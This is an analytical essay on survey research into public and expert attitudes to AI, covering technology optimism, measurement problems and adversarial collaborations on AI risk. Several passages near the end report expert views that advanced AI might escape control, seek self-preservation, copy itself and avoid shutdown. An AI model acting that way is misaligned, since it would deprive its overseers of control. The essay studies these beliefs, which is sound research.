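Interviewers in different countries seem to have asked the question or recorded the answers differently. This is almost certainly why no respondent in Morocco or Singapore is coded as not having heard of AI. In seven countries, at least 10% of respondents said they didn't know, gave no answer or have no usable record. Flanders and Nungsari found that treating "don't know" like "not heard of it" could change a country's share of people with an opinion by as much as 32 percentage points.

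Translation is a separate problem, because nobody has shown that the question about AI works in the same way across countries. The better-off question passed a test of this in an earlier round. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes 48 trial interviews in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. People generally took AI to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called every kind of AI "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people more than it helped. Pew's interviewers in 2019 and 2020 described AI as computer systems designed to imitate human behaviour, which may have made respondents think of robots.

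Poor translation distorts comparisons of national averages the most. It is less likely to create a false association within a country, because everyone who answers in the same language hears the same words. It could still weaken a real association if the words mean little to respondents. This could explain some of the gap between the 14.3 and 8.0 points.

Attitudes to AI shifted suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of an annual poll in 32 countries, when ChatGPT appeared, and have changed little since, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). Rice and Wu's data come from before the shift and Flanders and Nungsari's from after it, so excitement over chatbots can't explain the association. Because the two surveys used different questions, they can't show whether the association has become stronger or weaker.

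Smaller changes in opinion could still distort comparisons between countries interviewed at different times. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people worldwide who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. This four-point rise is about as large as the gap in favourable opinion between the secular and mixed groups. Flanders and Nungsari found almost no correlation between a country's interview date and its opinion of AI, but each country has only one date, so they couldn't separate the effect of timing from other national differences.

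### Good for humanity and still frightening

Neither survey asked about extinction or loss of human control. One South African in Gallup's trial interviews was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but also feared that "this thing is gonna kill us". He could reasonably have told the World Values Survey that AI is good for humanity or that it is bad, and neither answer would have recorded both his pride and his fear.

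A rough calculation suggests that the international results reveal little about fear of the singularity. In the secular group, optimism about science and technology correlates with opinions of AI at about 0.29. Coelho and colleagues found a correlation of −0.30 between Americans' opinions of AI and their fear of the singularity. If optimism were related to that fear only through people's general opinion of AI, the two would have an expected correlation of about −0.09 (0.29 × −0.30) and share less than 1% of their variation. The true relation could be stronger if optimism also calms people more directly, but a question about whether AI is good or bad can't be used to test this.

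YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* reports that, depending on the country, 9% to 16% of people put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. People who left AI out of their top three may still have thought it dangerous. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns in a poll of advanced and emerging economies by the research company Public First.

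## Whether AI is an exception for people who favour other technologies

In most of the countries surveyed, people who are optimistic about science and technology tend to think better of AI, but a sizeable minority of optimists still think AI is bad for humanity. This minority may favour most technologies but make an exception for AI. If many optimists do this, their general optimism about technology is a poor guide to what they think of AI.

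### Less worried than others, but still worried

Commentators often confuse whether optimists worry less than other people with whether most optimists are unworried. A hypothetical population of 1,000 people shows the difference.

| | Concerned about AI | Not concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 200 (40%) | 300 | 500 |
| Others | 325 (65%) | 175 | 500 |

Optimism predicts lower concern in this population (correlation −0.25). If you guessed that every optimist was unconcerned and everyone else was concerned, you would be right about 625 people, compared with 525 if you guessed that everyone was concerned. But 200 optimists are concerned, or 38% of all concerned people. If concern rose by 25 percentage points in both groups, the gap between them would stay the same, but most optimists would be concerned.

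Optimists are often a large majority, so many of them must share any widespread worry. The European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025) reports interviews with 34,207 people in the EU and eight other European countries in September and October 2024. In the EU, 83% said that science and technology have a positive influence on society overall, but 63% agreed that science makes our ways of life change too fast. Even if all of the remaining 17% agreed, at least 46% of the population must have held both views, which is more than half of the optimists.

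The same arithmetic applies to fear of losing control of AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about such scenarios. If that were true of the EU, at least 43% of the population, or about half of all optimists, would be both optimistic about science and technology and concerned about losing control of AI. This is only an illustration, because the polls come from different countries and people can tell a pollster they are concerned about a danger without feeling strongly about it. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research in which both experts and the public consider catastrophic risks unlikely. Still, when four in five people are optimists, some of them must share any very common worry.

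### A test for the exception

To find out who makes an exception of AI, a researcher has to ask the same people about several technologies. She then subtracts each person's AI rating from the average of that person's other ratings:

gap = average rating of the other technologies − rating of AI

Suppose a civil engineer rates six technologies from 1 (the risks far outweigh the benefits) to 5 (the benefits far outweigh the risks). She gives vaccines and solar power 5, biotechnology, nuclear power and space exploration 4, and AI 2. Her ratings for the other five average 4.4, a gap of 2.4 points from her rating for AI. Her neighbour gives vaccines and solar power 3, space exploration 2, and biotechnology, nuclear power and AI 1. His other ratings average 2.0, so his gap is 1.0. He rates AI lower than she does, but he dislikes most of the technologies, whereas AI is the only one she dislikes.

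A person's rating of a technology combines their general attitude to technology, how popular that technology is with everybody, and a remainder particular to that person and that technology, which includes some noise. Subtraction works because the general attitude is part of both numbers and cancels out. A habit of ticking high or low numbers, which is a problem for most scales that measure optimism, also cancels out.

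The gap is still noisy, however. If random error in a single rating has a standard deviation of 0.7, the error in a gap based on five other technologies has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 0.77. The neighbour's gap of 1.0 could easily be due to his mood that afternoon, though the engineer's gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

A more awkward problem is that optimists will tend to have larger gaps whatever they think of AI. Someone whose other ratings average 2 can't have a gap above 1, because the scale stops at 1. And because the gap is calculated by subtracting the AI rating from the average of the other ratings, the gap and that average are bound to be related. If AI ratings and the average of the others have the same spread and correlate at *r*, the gap will correlate with that average at √((1 − *r*)/2). With *r* at 0.4, that is 0.55. A researcher could mistake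 this correlation, which comes from the subtraction, for evidence that technology optimists are the people most likely to single out AI.

The remedy is to predict each person's AI rating from their other ratings and measure the shortfall, which is how far the actual rating falls below the prediction. Suppose the prediction is 1.5 plus half the average of the other ratings. The engineer's AI rating is then 1.7 points below her predicted 3.7, and her neighbour's is 1.5 points below his predicted 2.5. Both rate AI lower than expected for people with their general view of technology, and by almost the same amount. A careful study would report both the raw gap, which better measures whether someone rates AI below other technologies, and the shortfall, which better measures whether they are harder on AI than people who feel as they do about technology generally.

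She should also calculate a gap for each of the other technologies, because some people who love technology will reject nuclear power or gene editing. AI counts as an exception only if more people single it out than single out the others, or if they single it out more sharply. The engineer rates nuclear power at 4, the average of her other five ratings, so nuclear power is not an exception for her.

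O'Shaughnessy and colleagues came close to collecting the right data. Before asking about AI, they had Americans weigh the risks of five other technologies, from vaccines to coal-burning power plants, against their benefits. But for AI they asked about its benefits and whether people supported its use, so one set of answers can't simply be subtracted from the other. A researcher would first have to convert both sets to a common scale, for instance by measuring how far each person's answers were from the average. The main statistical model also left out the five ratings and used the techno-skepticism scale instead.

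Coal is an odd item in a list like this. Many people who are enthusiastic about new technology want to get rid of coal plants, so including coal makes them look less enthusiastic than they are. Suppose the engineer gives coal 1, vaccines 5 and the other three technologies 4. Her average is 3.6 and her AI gap is 1.6, but without coal her gap would be 2.25.

These comparisons measure concern about catastrophe only if the ratings do. The engineer may have given AI a lower rating because she expects it to ruin her profession. Her neighbour's son might give AI and vaccines 5 each and still think that AI is far more likely than any other technology to kill a tenth of humanity. To detect this kind of exception, the researcher would have to ask how likely each technology is to cause mass death and compare those answers in the same way.

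### AI beside other technologies in Europe

The European survey, part of the Eurobarometer series, asked the same people how each of nine technologies would affect our way of life over the next twenty years. The figures below are for the EU.

| Technology | Expected a positive effect, 2024 | Change since 2021, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 87% | New item |
| Information and communication technology | 79% | −3 |
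| Vaccines and combating infectious diseases | 77% | −9 |
| Nanotechnology | 76% | +3 |
| Brain and cognitive enhancement | 73% | +2 |
| Biotechnology and genetic engineering | 67% | −3 |
| Space exploration | 65% | −4 |
| Nuclear energy | 56% | +10 |
| Artificial intelligence | 55% | −6 |

AI came last, 17.5 points below the average of the other eight. Nuclear energy, measured the same way, was 16.4 points below. Europeans as a whole therefore treat AI as an exception to about the same degree as nuclear energy, which has divided them for decades. AI ranks far below brain enhancement, which is a little surprising because brain enhancement sounds at least as unsettling, but many people may have pictured dementia treatments.

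These percentages also limit how many optimists can have made an exception of AI. If 83% of people think well of science and technology overall and 55% expect good effects from AI, at least 28% hold the first view but not the second, which is about a third of the optimists. The share could be as high as 54%, if all of the 45% who didn't expect good effects from AI were optimists. If the two opinions were unrelated, it would be 45%. Optimists generally think better of AI than other people do, so the true share is probably between a third and 45%. Most European optimists therefore seem to be optimistic about AI too, but a large minority are not. Some of that minority expect AI to have no effect or don't know, so not all of them think it harmful.

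The published percentages don't show whether the same people reject both AI and nuclear energy. Since 55% favour one and 56% favour the other, anywhere from 11% to 55% of Europeans could favour both. Near the top of that range, mostly the same people would doubt both technologies, while near the bottom the doubters would be almost entirely different people, which would be evidence against a general disposition towards technology. A researcher with the individual answers could settle this quickly.

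Opinions of AI differ a good deal between countries, partly because opinions of technology in general do. Romanians were the least favourable to AI in the EU, with 40% expecting a positive effect and 48% a negative one. They were also the least favourable to renewable energy, vaccines and several other technologies on the list. On average, 54% of Romanians expected a positive effect from the seven technologies other than AI and nuclear energy, 14 points more than for AI. In the EU as a whole, the gap was 20 points. By this measure, Romanians make less of an exception of AI than other Europeans do, because they are less favourable to technology in general.

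In France, 66% expected good effects from nuclear energy and 44% from AI. In Malta the order was reversed, with 49% for nuclear energy and 69% for AI. In Türkiye, one of the eight countries outside the EU, AI reached 81%, ahead of nuclear energy (78%) and well ahead of vaccines (67%). The lower expectations of AI in France evidently do not come from a feature of the technology that everyone notices.

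AI's place at the bottom is also recent. In 2021 about 61% of people in the EU expected good effects from AI and 46% from nuclear energy. The European Commission advises caution in comparing the 2021 survey with the later one, because the pandemic had forced some countries to interview people online in 2021. The method changed completely in eleven countries and partly in six more. But a change of method should affect answers about every technology, and the share expecting good effects fell by six points for AI and by less than one point on average for the seven other technologies in both surveys. AI went from about 10 points below them to about 15.

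That is some evidence that Europeans came to see AI as more of an exception after chatbots appeared in late 2022. But over the same period opinions of vaccines fell further than opinions of AI, and opinions of nuclear energy rose ten points, possibly because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Opinions of a single technology can evidently change a lot for reasons specific to that technology. The question also didn't mention catastrophe.

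### Fear of AI, of technology or of everything

Someone may rate AI as dangerous because she rates everything as dangerous. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg included this tendency, general risk sensitivity, in his explanation of how people perceive risks. To check for it, the test could also ask about dangers that have nothing to do with technology. In the invented example below, three people rate how dangerous various things are from 1 to 5.

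| | Earthquakes | Floods | Nuclear power | Gene editing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man who worries about everything | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| A woman who distrusts technology | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| A technology enthusiast who fears AI | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

All three give AI the highest rating, so they would look the same in a poll about AI alone. The woman who distrusts technology stands out when the two technologies in the middle are compared with the natural disasters, because she rates the technologies three points higher and the other two people show no difference. When AI is compared with those technologies, the enthusiast stands out, rating AI 3.5 points higher, against 0.5 for the others.

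Risk sensitivity is different from the risk aversion that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured. Someone can refuse to ski or gamble without believing that the world is full of dangers.

Experts may make an exception in favour of their own field. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite research, including 1993 work by Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg, as suggesting that experts tend to be particularly tolerant of risks from technology close to their own discipline. A nuclear engineer could therefore be calm about reactors and alarmed by AI, and an AI engineer the reverse, even if they feel the same about technology in general. Recording people's occupations would help researchers interpret differences between their views of AI and of other technologies.

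Some attitudes seem to carry over from one technology to another. Earlier studies summarised by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that techno-skepticism partly explains disagreement over nuclear waste, adaptation to climate change and self-driving cars. The Dutch study *Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?* found that spirituality and aversion to tampering with nature each predicted scepticism about AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing. Lower faith in science partly explained the links between scepticism and both religiosity and spirituality.

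*Why such distrust in science?*, from CORDIS, the EU's service for publicising research results, describes this kind of spirituality as a New Age or post-Christian outlook that dismisses both religious and scientific authority and values personal experience as a source of knowledge. It is spreading in western Europe as religion declines. Political ideology, by contrast, did not influence scepticism about the three technologies, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023), where the study's lead researchers work. The university also reports that religious people were somewhat sceptical about nanotechnology, though that link was inconsistent and may have appeared in only one of the two samples.

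These results are evidence against the idea that people see AI as entirely different from other technologies, since some people distrust it for reasons that also apply to nanotechnology. They don't show that the same people distrust all three technologies. If aversion to tampering with nature correlated at 0.3 with scepticism about AI and at 0.3 with scepticism about gene editing, and nothing else connected the two kinds of scepticism, they would correlate at only 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3), and many people would be sceptical about one technology but relaxed about the other.

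The Dutch findings also raise the possibility that the exception is wider than AI. A person could welcome solar panels, semiconductors and high-speed trains but reject both AI and gene editing because they seem to interfere with nature or with what it is to be human. The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a report on a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, found that the public believes large AI laboratories are "playing God", which is a familiar complaint about genetic engineering. The list of technologies for the gap test should therefore include a few that people commonly think unnatural, because someone who rates AI lower than solar power and trains, but no lower than gene editing, isn't objecting to AI in particular.

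### Enthusiasts who worry

Some researchers divide the public into groups of like-minded people instead of correlating one attitude with another. Campaigners use this method, called audience segmentation, to decide whom to address. Two recent segmentation studies identified groups of people who are both keen on AI and worried about it.

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to engage with AI's risks, ran its survey in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, respondents placed themselves between two opposed statements on each of fifteen questions. The researchers combined related questions into a smaller number of dimensions, then used a program to find clusters of people with similar scores and calculate the probability that each person belonged to each cluster. They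 chose twenty clusters and assigned each person to the most likely one, for an average of about 500 people per cluster.

One cluster, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", represents about 20 million people in the five countries. They tend to be highly educated and politically active, and most have mid-level white-collar jobs, often technical ones. They use AI avidly and are more willing than average to trust it with their finances or with mentoring their children. But they are also very worried about it, and were twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.

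This group shows that some people favour technology in general but fear AI, and that they aren't vanishingly rare. It doesn't show that such fear is common among technology optimists, because the researchers singled out five of the twenty clusters whose members were more concerned about some aspect of AI, or thought their jobs more exposed to it, and were readier to take part in civic action. Any pro-technology cluster among the five was therefore bound to be worried or exposed, and technology enthusiasts who are relaxed about AI may well have been in other clusters.

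The Tech-Positive Urbanites are not making an AI exception in the sense of the gap test either. They are positive about AI too, and would probably rate it highly alongside vaccines and solar power, so their gaps would be small. They also worry about AI, but a question about whether it is good or bad would not detect that. Similarly, in the fifth round of Ipsos's annual AI survey, almost as many people said AI made them excited as said it made them nervous, and often the same people said both.

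The Tech-Positive Urbanites worry mainly about jobs, money and their future well-being. In discussion groups they linked this worry to a wider loss of control, but the people quoted meant control by the rich and by "tech bros", not by machines. The foundation's later test of campaign messages suggests that this is typical. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans repeatedly saw four of eighteen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best and those about existential risk did worst, though existential risk came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The method measures only relative appeal, and someone can believe that AI may end humanity without thinking a petition would help.

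*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) sorts the British public into six groups, using a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults. Overall, 69% were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited. In three of the groups, more than four in five people had used AI, but the three groups had very different opinions of it.

| Group | Share of adults | Had used AI | Concerned about AI's future |
|---|---|---|---|
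| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 81% | 27% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 83% | 46% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 82% | 81% |

Across the three groups, about 52% of members were concerned, compared with a little over 80% of the rest of the population. This resembles the invented population of 1,000, except that here more than half of the less worried group were worried. People with experience of AI were less concerned on average, but that experience was a poor predictor of any one person's opinion.

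Stone formed the groups from people's attitudes to AI, including how concerned and excited they were, so it is unsurprising that the groups differ in concern. Comparing them by their use of AI is more informative, but people can use a chatbot without believing that technology improves the world, and many use AI because their employer expects it. The Pragmatic Sceptics are the most educated of the six groups, and only 10% of them trust the government to control AI. They may include technology optimists who make an exception of AI, people who dislike most new technology but use it anyway, and people who mainly distrust the government. A few questions about vaccines, nuclear power and gene editing would have separated these people.

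The British survey did ask about dangers closer to catastrophe, and at least a third of respondents were extremely concerned about nuclear risk from AI. But respondents thought some of the outcomes they feared a great deal were comparatively unlikely, including biological weapons and threats to the control of nuclear weapons. They found loss of privacy and the replacement of low-paid jobs both alarming and likely. If optimists follow the same pattern, many of them could truthfully tell one pollster that they are very concerned about an AI catastrophe and another that they don't expect one.

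## Whether optimism itself explains low concern

If optimism about technology itself makes people worry less about AI, then someone who became more optimistic, but didn't change in any other way, would become less concerned about an AI catastrophe. The correlations found so far can't show this, because several other explanations would also account for them.

### Rival explanations

| Rival | How it could produce the association | Design that would separate it from optimism |
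|---|---|---|
| Use of AI tools | Some people have to use chatbots at work, which makes them both fonder of technology and calmer about AI | Give a random half of a group of non-users free access and training, then compare the halves |
| Gender | Men may be both more optimistic and calmer | Compare optimists with others among women and among men separately |
| Education | Schooling may change views of technology and of AI independently | Compare people born just before and just after a rise in the school-leaving age |
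| Expected personal benefit | A programmer who is getting richer from AI has a reason to praise technology and to play down the danger | Follow people whose prospects change, for instance when AI enters their occupation |
| A general liking for things | Someone who rates everything favourably will give technology a high score and AI's dangers a low one | Measure her liking for unrelated things, such as architecture, and control for it |
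| Similar wording | Two sets of agree-or-disagree statements pick up the same habits of answering | Measure optimism with a choice between two answers and catastrophe with a percentage, some weeks apart |
| Views of AI | Fear of AI lowers a person's opinion of technology as a whole | Measure optimism years before concern, or randomly assign news about AI and see whether optimism changes |

Gender and education are the easiest to control for. Optimism about technology can't change an adult's gender and rarely changes how long she spent at school, so controlling for them removes little or none of optimism's effect. They also can't explain the whole association, since attitudes to science and innovation still predicted concern in Palm and colleagues' American survey after the researchers controlled for both.

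AI use and expected benefit are harder, because each could be a rival to optimism or a result of it.

### What happens when a researcher controls for AI use

Suppose a survey finds that optimism and concern correlate at −0.30, optimism and AI use at 0.50, and AI use and concern at −0.45. These numbers are invented. The partial correlation is the correlation between optimism and concern that remains once AI use has been taken into account:

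partial *r* = (−0.30 − 0.50 × −0.45) / √((1 − 0.50²) × (1 − 0.45²)) = −0.075 / 0.773 ≈ −0.10

Optimism and concern shared 9% of their variation before the adjustment and share about 1% after it. Nearly all of the association has gone.

Statistical adjustment can't show whether optimism lowers concern, because the three correlations among optimism, AI use and concern would be the same under two different explanations. If people use AI because their employers make them, and this use changes both their optimism and their concern, then optimism itself has no effect. But optimists may instead try chatbots because they are optimists, find them useful and a bit clumsy, and stop being afraid. Optimism would then lower concern, and adjusting for AI use would hide the effect.

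How much of the correlation between optimism and concern disappears after controlling for AI use depends on how strongly AI use correlates with each of them and how well the survey measures it. If those correlations were 0.20 and −0.20 instead of 0.50 and −0.45, the partial correlation would be −0.27, close to the original correlation. If the question about AI use has a reliability of only 0.6, the observed correlations with AI use shrink, and the partial correlation in the first example is −0.19 instead of −0.10. Measuring a rival explanation poorly therefore makes optimism look more important than it is.

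### The affect heuristic

The most interesting rival explanation is that a single feeling influences both answers. Psychologists call a feeling that something is good or bad "affect", and a mental shortcut a "heuristic". Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to explain why people who see large benefits in a technology usually see small risks. In reality, risk and benefit should if anything rise together, because useful activities can be safe or dangerous, but society tends to ban those that are dangerous and useless. The researchers suggested that people judge both risk and benefit from their overall feeling about the technology, rather than working out each separately.

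Their first experiment used time pressure, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on feelings. Fifty-four psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits to society of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. A random half could take as long as they liked, while the others had 5.2 seconds for each rating before the computer began to beep. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings of the same item averaged −0.12 among students with unlimited time and −0.37 among those under time pressure. Carelessness can't easily explain this, since careless answers are noisier and noise weakens correlations. With fewer than 30 students in each group, the correlation for any one item is unreliable, but 19 of the 23 were more negative under time pressure.

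The second experiment comes closer to testing cause. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. The researchers randomly assigned each student to passages that made the risks sound high, the risks low, the benefits high or the benefits low. Each passage discussed only risks or only benefits. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. Passages about high benefits also lowered perceived risk. But reading that nuclear power or food preservatives had few benefits did not make them seem riskier.

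Across all 657 trials, the judgement that the passage didn't address moved in the predicted direction 34% of the time, moved the opposite way 22% of the time and did not change in the rest. Finucane and colleagues put more weight on the half of the trials in which the passage had changed the judgement it was aimed at, where the figures were 45% and 23%. The figures for all trials are safer to rely on, because the people whom a passage persuades are no longer a random group. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two larger studies that again found a strong negative relation between risk and benefit judgements across three technologies.

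The affect heuristic is one way optimism could cause low concern about AI. A person who expects wonderful things from technology feels good about AI, and that feeling makes the danger seem small. But the heuristic could also make general optimism irrelevant. If feelings about AI in particular are what matter, they may come from a helpful chatbot or a frightening film, regardless of what the person thinks of other technologies, such as vaccines. The students also rated how "risky" familiar things were, which is a different judgment from how likely something is to kill everyone.

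An experiment that raised people's optimism without mentioning AI could separate these possibilities, but it would have to be large. Suppose an essay on vaccines and clean energy raises optimism by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of optimism lowers concern by 0.3 standard deviations. The essay's readers would then be 0.09 standard deviations (0.3 × 0.3) less concerned than people who read something neutral. The experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. An experiment on 200 people that found no difference would be almost no evidence either way.

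### Mediation in Toronto

*Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter by Mansell, Beyer and colleagues, examines why people with different politics feel differently about AI. It uses mediation analysis, a common method where experiments are impractical, which tries to split an association into the routes that produce it. The data come from a non-random survey of about 5,400 Toronto residents in summer 2023. About 61% of respondents supported the use of AI, but 47% thought its use should be restricted and 38% thought it should be encouraged.

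The total association between right-wing politics and support for AI was tiny. People one standard deviation further to the right were 0.079 standard deviations more in favour of encouraging AI and 0.039 more supportive of its use, after adjusting for age, gender, education, income, familiarity with AI and several other variables.

The next step is to see whether politics is related to each possible mediator, namely openness to experience and three kinds of optimism. The survey measured optimism by agreement with the statement "In general, I am optimistic about" the future, technology or artificial intelligence. Each person saw only one version, chosen at random.

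| Possible mediator | Difference per standard deviation further right | Standard error | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | −0.161 | 0.023 | 1,846 |
| Optimism about the future | 0.071 | 0.046 | 577 |
| Optimism about technology | 0.016 | 0.042 | 631 |
| Optimism about AI | 0.158 | 0.043 | 619 |

The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is hard to distinguish from zero. So people on the right were more optimistic about AI but not noticeably more optimistic about technology.

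The last step is to estimate how strongly the mediator predicts views of AI among people with the same politics, and to multiply that by the mediator's association with politics. If one standard deviation of technology optimism added 0.5 to support for encouraging AI (an invented figure), technology optimism would account for 0.016 × 0.5 = 0.008, or a tenth of the 0.079. With the same 0.5, optimism about AI would account for all of it (0.158 × 0.5 = 0.079). But saying that people want to encourage AI because they are optimistic about AI explains little.

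Mansell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all three kinds of optimism mediate the relation between politics and AI. They seem to have reasoned that politics stopped being a significant predictor once they included one of the optimism questions. But only about 600 people answered each question, compared with almost 4,600 in the original analysis. At that size, the standard error on the 0.039 would rise from 0.015 to about 0.04, and the association would usually lose its significance even if the added variable were irrelevant. About three times as many people answered the openness questions. There the larger association with ideology stayed significant and the smaller one did not, as one would expect from sample size alone.

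Technology optimism is a better candidate for explaining differences between parties. Liberal voters scored about 0.40 standard deviations higher on optimism than voters for the left-wing New Democratic Party, and about 0.17 higher on support for using AI. If each standard deviation of optimism added 0.4 to support, optimism would account for 0.16 of the 0.17 difference in support.

Even so, this would not show that optimism causes support. The multiplication would also give 0.16 if people who had come to like AI then described themselves as optimistic about technology, or if a fear of losing their jobs had made New Democrats gloomier about both technology and AI. Because respondents answered everything in one questionnaire, the researcher has to assume which way the influence runs, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did in their model of techno-skepticism.

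Mansell and colleagues object more basically to the whole approach, calling measures of technology optimism tautological because they explain support for one technology by good feelings about technology. This is a fair criticism of studies of whether people like AI, but it applies less to concern about catastrophe, which is a separate question from whether technology has made life better. It does mean, though, that finding an effect of optimism would not explain why some people are optimists.

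### What experts believe about AI

Whether people see AI as a tool or an agent may matter more to their concern about its risks than their feelings about technology. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he contacted, and found that their answers fell into two clusters. Those in the first saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

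Unlike general optimism, these beliefs are directly about the risk. Someone who thinks an off switch will always work has a reason to be calm, even if she thinks technology has done more harm than good. The beliefs also correlated with how soon people wanted artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs" 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it. It is unclear which way the influence runs, since believing in the off switch may make people want AI sooner, or wanting it soon may motivate the belief.

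Field thinks some of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Among experts who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, correlated at only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which means the two share about 5% of their variation. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, and most of the ten or so safety researchers in the sample came from a safety fellowship, so they were bound to be well informed and concerned.

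As part of the survey, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about powerful technology or an ordinary magazine article about AI misuse, and measured their beliefs before and after. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. This is evidence against the idea that a little information would change experts' minds, but it is weak because only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text.

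The industry professionals also showed no sign of the contempt for caution that technology enthusiasts are stereotyped as having. Although they agreed more than academics did that catastrophic risks are overstated (an average of 3.57 against 3.27), they disagreed more strongly that safety work wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). Fewer than 20 of them took part, so these differences may not be real.

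People who know less about AI seem easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. Afterwards, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and people who already knew the subject shifted less. The audience had chosen to come, and people who have just heard a speaker may give the answer they think she wants. Still, a 20-point rise in one evening is hard to attribute to a change in people's lasting attitudes towards technology.

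### Eight weeks of argument

If people had low concern mainly out of ignorance, long and careful discussion should make them more concerned. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptical of AI risk, and nine of these were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI, whom the project found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, where such concern is common.

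Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change came from events outside the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

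Sceptics and concerned participants had similar expectations of technical progress, so these do not explain the gap in concern. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not explain the gap either.

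The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought it would be harder for an AI to kill every human, less common for AIs to develop goals that lead to extinction, and more likely that society would respond adequately. But the sceptics were not very optimistic about technology. They put the chance of disaster over the next thousand years at 30%, counting outcomes such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery, compared with the concerned group's 40%.

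Some sceptics objected to being thought unconcerned. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." A questionnaire about worry might have grouped such people with those who put the risk at 25%.

Rosenberg and colleagues found broader differences in how people reason behind these beliefs. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as humans were to large mammals on most continents. These are dispositions of a kind, but neither is optimism about technology. Someone who dislikes new technology could share the sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly.

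The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would bring them closer together. The best they found was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

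The groups' failure to converge extends beyond these 22 people. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe an earlier and longer tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side moved the other much. The pattern may also extend beyond AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. Asked whether anyone had shifted their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% no and 41% that it was complicated.

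Personality may still play some part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* mentions that the sceptics met more deadlines and answered more emails, which suggests they were more conscientious. It also mentions that some early reviewers suspected the concerned group of being more open to new experiences. But the project selected people based on their forecasts, and each side had only eleven members, so a few punctual superforecasters could account for the difference.

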